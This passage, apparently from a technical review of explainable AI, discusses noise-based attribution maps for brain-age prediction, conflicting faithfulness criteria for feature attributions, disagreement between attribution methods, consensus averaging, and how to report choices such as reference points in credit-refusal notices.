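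A linear network shows what this procedure measures. If f = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b and voxel i receives independent noise with standard deviation sᵢ, the expected squared error rises by Σ wᵢ²sᵢ². Treating sᵢ as the mask and ignoring its limits, the best noise level is

sᵢ = √(r/2) / |wᵢ|

A voxel with a weight of 0.1 tolerates noise of 2.2, and one with a weight of 0.05 tolerates 4.5. The map therefore ranks voxels by the absolute size of their weights and, like the gradient, measures sensitivity.

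The loss also compares the noisy prediction with the person's real age, not with the network's original prediction. If a nonlinear network predicts 66 for a 60-year-old, noise that moves the output to 60 lowers the loss, so the map does not exactly explain the prediction of 66. Bintsi and colleagues standardised the scans and set the minimum noise level to 1, so even the most important voxels received noise as large as the normal variation in a scan. The network had not seen scans this noisy in training. (The paper's printed formula would instead add a constant of 1 everywhere.)

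Bintsi and colleagues averaged the maps over the test group and kept the most important 10% of voxels. These lay mainly in and around the hippocampus, in the brain stem, near the ventricles and in central areas. The team cites agreement with research on ageing brains as support for the maps. However, the selected voxels left out the cortex, where Walhovd and colleagues found some of the strongest and most consistent age differences, and included the brain stem, the one structure where they did not find consistent differences.

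Bintsi and colleagues attribute the cortex's absence from the map to the narrow age range and to UK Biobank's alignment of the scans, which can remove subtle differences in the cortex. Both explanations are reasonable, but they place the fault in the network and its data rather than in the map. If agreement is taken as evidence for the map and disagreement as evidence against the network, the comparison can never show that the map is wrong.

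The method itself may also have caused the cortex to be overlooked. Suppose one region has 100 voxels with a weight of 0.1 each and another has 10,000 voxels with a weight of 0.001 each. Raising every voxel in either region by one unit adds 10 years to the prediction. But adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each voxel changes the prediction by about 5 years in the first region and only half a year in the second, because noise across thousands of voxels largely cancels. The method would therefore mark the small region and overlook the large one. SmoothGrad with a 99th-percentile score would rank them the same way, and tests on the local targets of stage 1 would not reveal the problem.

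### Changing the brain and predicting the age again

A perturbation test could check these maps against the network's behavior. The tester would replace one region of a scan at a time and record the change in predicted age, using randomly chosen regions of the same size as a control. Replacing a whole region changes all its voxels together, so the test would treat the compact and the diffuse region above in the same way. Blurring or sharpening scans without changing the anatomy would also show whether the network uses blur as a cue.

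The test could help settle the dispute over MS. A tester could edit a patient's scan so that the ventricles are the size found in a similar healthy person. If the predicted age fell by several years, that would indicate that the enlarged ventricles had raised the prediction, as the LRP maps suggest. If it hardly changed, that would support the other group of methods. Research on ageing can't settle this, because a network could plausibly either use the ventricles or discount them in MS.

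Blanking out the ventricles would create an impossible brain, and changing their size means moving the tissue around them. A generative model could make a more realistic change. In *ICAM-reg*, Bass, da Silva and colleagues (2021) trained such a model to turn scans of older brains into younger-looking ones and mapped the differences. A tester could apply such a change to one region at a time, though the generative model would itself need checking.

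Lesions are easier to replace. *Brain Age Estimation on T2‐FLAIR Scans for Application to Multiple Sclerosis* combines SmoothGrad maps with a test of this kind. The researchers located white-matter lesions in healthy people's scans, filled them in by inpainting, and compared the predicted ages before and after. The difference, in years, comes directly from the network's predictions, so it can reveal an effect of lesions even if a SmoothGrad map shows little relevance in them.

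## When faithfulness tests rank explanations in opposite order

After editing one region of a brain scan and predicting the age again, a tester needs a rule for scoring the explanation from the new predictions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that well-known rules can rank the same explanations in opposite order, even with the same model, input and replacement values.

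Two criteria are rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model output, they rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders of faithfulness. A tie doesn't count as a reversal.

### Three criteria and three winners

Their proof compares three criteria. Let R be the set of the k features with the highest attributions:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with R replaced)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with everything except R replaced)

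infidelity = E[ ( Σ φᵢIᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ]

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction falls when the top features are removed. Low sufficiency is good because it means the top features alone keep the prediction from falling. Infidelity should also be low, since it measures the difference between the actual change in output when the input is changed by I and the change that the attributions predict.

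The example has four inputs, each 0 or 1. The input to explain is all ones, the reference point is all zeros, and R contains two features. These are the outputs that the calculation needs:

| Inputs left at 1 | Output |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 17 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 18 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 19 |
| 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 7 |
| 1, 4 | 5 |
| 3, 4 | 6 |

Three attributions then score as follows, with the best result in each column in bold:

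| Attribution | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1, 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B: (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2, 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C: (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3, 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Attribution A lists exactly how far the output falls when each input alone is set to zero. Infidelity changes one input at a time here, so A scores a perfect 0. But A has the worst sufficiency, because its top two inputs, 1 and 2, produce an output of only 1 on their own. Removing C's top two inputs, 3 and 4, leaves only inputs 1 and 2 and lowers the output from 20 to 1, so C has the best comprehensiveness.

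Interactions cause the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness. In an additive model, comprehensiveness is the total effect of the features in R, and sufficiency is the total effect of all the others. The two add up to f(x) − f(x′), so a set that does better on one also does better on the other. Infidelity can conflict with comprehensiveness even in an additive model. If two features contribute 5 and 4, the attribution (4.4, 4.6) does better on infidelity than (50, 1) because its values are closer to the true contributions, but it does worse on comprehensiveness when only the top-ranked feature is removed, because it ranks the wrong feature first.

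A single constructed example is enough to prove that the tests are not equivalent, so the proof does not show how often they reverse rankings in practice. Insertion and deletion scores diverged on the CERN data, which suggests that conflicts also occur outside constructed examples.

Another approach is to test the criteria themselves. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes diagnosticity, a measure Chan and others introduced in 2022 of how well a criterion separates meaningful explanations from random ones. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scored better on it than the other criteria compared. The same two criteria disagree about B and C. Telling an informed explanation from a random one is much easier than choosing between two informed ones.

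### Amounts, order or a set of features

Shanklin and colleagues write every criterion in one form:

Faith(e) = A [ ℓ(ω) ], with comparisons ω drawn from ν

Here ν determines which altered inputs the tester compares with x, ℓ scores each comparison, and A combines the scores, usually by averaging. The paper rewrites eight published criteria in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. For example, comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve both give higher scores to larger falls in the output. They differ only in ν, because the first removes a single set of features and the second averages over sets of increasing size. The form does not cover retraining tests, which change the model as well as the input.

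Faithfulness correlation is also on the list. Bhatt, Weller and Moura defined it in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) as

Corr( f(x) − f(x with S replaced), Σ φᵢ over S )

over random sets S of one fixed size. They warn that a sample of sets may give an inaccurate estimate. With the 38 inputs of the Bangalore network, there are already 501,942 sets of five.

The criteria use different parts of an attribution:

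| Criterion | What it uses | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | the amounts | nothing, for the changes tested |
| Faithfulness correlation | relative sizes | the unit, and any constant added to every attribution |
| Area over the perturbation curve, insertion | the order | the amounts |
| Comprehensiveness, sufficiency | which features are in the top k | the order within the top k, and the amounts |

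For the house price, with the average house as the reference point and one feature per set, the Shapley values (50, 110, −20) have a faithfulness correlation of 0.999. So does the list (800, 1,400, 100), although its amounts are far too large and its sign for age is wrong. That list would score poorly on infidelity, but infidelity multiplies each attribution by the size of the change, so contributions must first be converted to amounts per unit. The two houses differ by 20 square metres, so a contribution of 50 thousand euros becomes 2.5 thousand euros per square metre.

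Shanklin and colleagues argue that these tests conflict because they measure different things, not because of measurement error. A list of attributions can be read as a set of amounts, a ranking or a selection of important features, and requiring an explanation to be accurate does not settle which reading is intended. The argument is convincing for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, since a feature can be necessary for a prediction without being enough to produce it.

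### Which way the output should move

In a footnote, Shanklin and colleagues restrict their analysis to scores with a fixed direction, such as a classifier's score for the predicted class. To apply the signed criteria to other regression problems, an evaluator must first specify which changes in the output count in favour of the explanation.

The example house shows how much this matters. If the reference point is the house elsewhere, with 170 square metres, a rate of 2 and an age of 20, the reference price is 350, compared with 370 for the example house. In one explanation, location is the main reason for the difference, and in another, area is. Replacing the example house's location with the reference house's lowers the price from 370 to 250. Replacing its area instead raises the price to 520, because the reference house is larger. Age has no effect, since both houses are at least 20 years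 old.

| Criterion | Location | Area | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, signed (high is good) | 120 | −150 | location |
| Comprehensiveness, absolute (high is good) | 120 | 150 | area |
| Sufficiency, signed (low is good) | −150 | 120 | location |
| Sufficiency, absolute (low is good) | 150 | 120 | area |

Both signed criteria rank location first, while both absolute criteria rank area first. A seller who wants to know what raises the price needs a signed criterion. A buyer who wants to know why the house isn't more expensive needs a signed criterion with the sign reversed, and a tester looking for the feature with the largest effect in either direction needs an absolute one.

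In regression, signed sufficiency also counts overshooting the prediction as extra support. Keeping only the location gives a price of 520 thousand euros, which is 150 thousand above the prediction, and this excess improves the score. If a set of features is supposed to reproduce the prediction, the absolute version makes more sense.

### Why attribution methods disagree

Similar differences explain much of the disagreement between attribution methods. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained regression networks on data from formulas of the form

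y = β₀ + β₁g(x₁) + … + β_p g(x_p) + noise

where g is linear, piecewise linear or has jumps. In the main simulations there were 12 features and 200 repetitions. For each feature, they correlated its attributions across 1,000 test cases with its true effects.

With standardised inputs, most methods that estimate contributions correlated strongly with the true effects. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley-based methods did well throughout, while Input×Gradient weakened when effects were nonlinear. The plain gradient, which measures sensitivity, failed. Koenen and Wright conclude that disagreement comes mainly from different reference points rather than differences in quality.

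Two attribution methods can correlate perfectly on each feature and still rank the features differently. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ averages 0 and x₂ averages 2, and the case to explain is (1.5, 2). Measured from zero, the contributions are 1.5 and 2, so x₂ ranks first. Measured from the averages, they are 1.5 and 0, so x₁ ranks first. Yet the two attributions of x₂ always differ by exactly 2, so their correlation across cases is 1. Koenen and Wright saw a similar pattern in COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, where many methods correlated highly on each feature but ranked the features differently for the same person.

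As with the CERN data, standardising the inputs removes part of the disagreement, because methods with a built-in reference of zero then have the same reference as those that use the average. Without standardisation, the zero-reference methods did worse, especially on nonlinear effects.

These conclusions hold for additive formulas with independent features, a limit that Koenen and Wright acknowledge. With an interaction such as floor area times location rate, the Shapley value of area is (a − a′)(q + q′)/2. Changing the reference rate q′ changes the multiplier as well as the starting point, so even the correlation across houses can fall. The networks' errors also affect the correlations. The networks accounted for 91–92% of the variance when effects were linear but only 57–60% when they had jumps, although random noise in the target explains some of that shortfall.

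The plain gradient did well in a second simulation, unlike in the first. Only ten of the 20 features affected the output, and the test was whether each method ranked those ten highest for every test case. The gradient did this almost perfectly for linear effects. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with a single reference point did noticeably worse, probably in part because an important feature close to its reference value contributes almost nothing to that prediction. The gradient is therefore good for finding which features a model uses, but poor for measuring their contributions.

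### Combining methods by consensus

Some researchers respond to disagreement by averaging. Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés (2025), in *WISCA*, combine six kinds of explanation, including SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance, which measures how much a model's accuracy falls when someone shuffles a feature. For regression, each method that explains single predictions adds

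(1/N) · Σ φ̃ · exp(−α|y − ŷ|)

to a feature's score. The sum runs over N samples, φ̃ is the attribution rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, y is the true output and ŷ the prediction.

They tested WISCA on six synthetic data sets, of which these two are regression problems:

| Features | Samples | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2,500 | sin(F60) + cos(F58) + tanh(F56) + F1 |
| 30 | 2,000 | F19⁴ − F21³ + F24² − F26 |

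The score, called the hit rate, gives credit for each relevant feature based on its rank and reaches 1 when the four relevant features fill the top four places. WISCA was the only consensus rule to score 1 on both data sets for all six model types. Simple averaging came close, while counting how often a feature appeared near the top did clearly worse on the second data set.

The test was fairly easy, however, because even a linear regression can find the relevant features. All features lie between 0 and 1, and in that range every term in both formulas only rises or only falls. Banegas-Luna and colleagues report that ranking features by linear regression coefficients worked about as well as WISCA. The hit rate also doesn't measure the size or sign of the attributions, or the order of the four relevant features.

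The formula has two weaknesses as a measure of faithfulness. First, its rescaling can rank a feature that the model ignores above one that it uses. The house's contributions of 50, 110 and −20 become 0.54, 1 and 0. An ignored feature, with a contribution of zero, would get 0.15 and so rank above age, which lowers the predicted price by 20 thousand euros. Second, the exponential weight reduces the influence of inaccurate predictions, although a faithful attribution has to explain those too. The weight also depends on the unit of price unless α is adjusted to match. The house sold for 395 thousand euros and the model predicted 370 thousand, so with α = 1 the weight is 0.98 if prices are in millions and practically zero if they are in thousands.

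Banegas-Luna and colleagues say that when the data are real, people must validate the result, which replaces a test of faithfulness with one of plausibility. They report that two models gave casual riders a very negative attribution on a bike-rental data set, and interpret this as meaning that fewer casual riders lead to more rentals. But total rentals in that data set are the sum of registered and casual riders, so each extra casual rider adds one rental. A negative contribution could be right for a day with few casual riders, but it cannot show that fewer casual riders generally lead to more rentals.

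### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between methods means little if they perform the same calculation. Sarpong and Commey list several such overlaps. Input×Gradient matches basic LRP on the ocean maps, and it is also a one-step approximation of Integrated Gradients with a zero reference. Agreement among these three methods may therefore reflect one shared calculation rather than independent evidence.

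Several methods can also agree on a wrong value. For the 30-year-old house, the gradient, Input×Gradient and SmoothGrad with noise of a year or two all give age a value of zero, while occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give −20. Leaving out occlusion turns this tie into a majority for zero, so the result of a vote depends on which methods are chosen, even when the model stays the same. The methods also split three against three over the ventricles of patients with multiple sclerosis.

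Agreement is more informative when the methods answer the same question with different calculations. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both divide the difference in prediction from the same reference point, but they can treat interactions differently. If they agree, the result probably does not depend on how interactions are treated. A disagreement, such as the one on the smaller of two inputs, means the model must contain an interaction that they divide differently.

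Sarpong and Commey go too far in holding that a disagreement reveals something about the model only to the extent that the methods share a reference point, a path between inputs, a rule for absent features and a way of altering inputs. Two exact methods that share all of these will usually return the same numbers, and the smaller-of-two-inputs example is informative because the path differs.

Even when attribution methods are well chosen, their agreement does not show that the reference point they share is suitable. In the climate-model experiment, Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP agreed, but this did not help decide which of the four reference maps suited the user's question.

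### Stating the choices in advance

Shanklin and colleagues want testers to report the comparisons, the scoring rule and the method of averaging, and to justify them by the purpose of the explanation. Their case study is the notice of principal reasons that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. A procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo picks the reasons with the largest Shapley values, computed relative to an approved applicant. The model's output is the log-odds of default, a continuous score that rises with predicted risk.

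In their example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2 each for credit history and credit use, 3 for missed payments and 2.5 for recent applications, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor.

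Ranking factors by their individual effects is not clearly better. The resulting notice would list credit history and credit use, but correcting both lowers the score by only 4, compared with 5.5 for the factors in the Shapley notice. A notice chosen by comprehensiveness would list missed payments and one of the two interacting factors, and correcting those lowers the score by 7. An applicant looking for a mistake in the record, an applicant planning improvements and a regulator checking the lender's reasoning could reasonably prefer different notices.

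The notice's purpose is to explain a refusal, so Shanklin and colleagues favour an applicant who only just qualified as the reference point, rather than one far above the threshold. They leave open how the notice should treat interactions.

Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist covers the question (the model and its output, the features and the reference point), the method (the replacement rule, the path or sampling design, the axioms and the approximation error) and the evidence (a randomisation check, scores for faithfulness and stability, and known failure modes). When two methods disagree, they advise first checking that both explain the same output with the same features, then comparing reference points and replacement rules, and finally measuring approximation error. They consider a disagreement substantive only if it remains after these checks.

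For the house price, the most important entries might be:

| Choice | Entry | Dispute it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Question | what makes this house dearer than the average one | signed or absolute changes |
| Reference point | 100 square metres, rate 2, 10 years old | location or area as the main reason |
| Replacement rule | the reference house's values, without retraining | which altered houses to test |
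| Claim | amounts in thousands of euros | infidelity or a ranking score |
| Interactions | average over all orders | 50 and 110, or 60 and 120 |

Such entries would remove disagreements caused by people answering different questions. They cannot show that the question was a good one or that the network behaves sensibly on the altered inputs. A complete entry can also be hard to interpret. For example, one of Sarpong and Commey's illustrations reports an infidelity of 0.012 for a model that predicts the probability of default. Because infidelity is a squared error, this small-looking number corresponds to a typical error of 11 percentage points.

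Both papers recommend that authors report their choices, but neither requires them to commit to those choices before seeing the scores. A tester could run all eight criteria, publish only the one on which a favoured method wins, and still fill in every item of the checklist truthfully. Testers could prevent this by fixing the question, the reference point, the replacement rule and the criterion before the first run, which would take almost no extra work.
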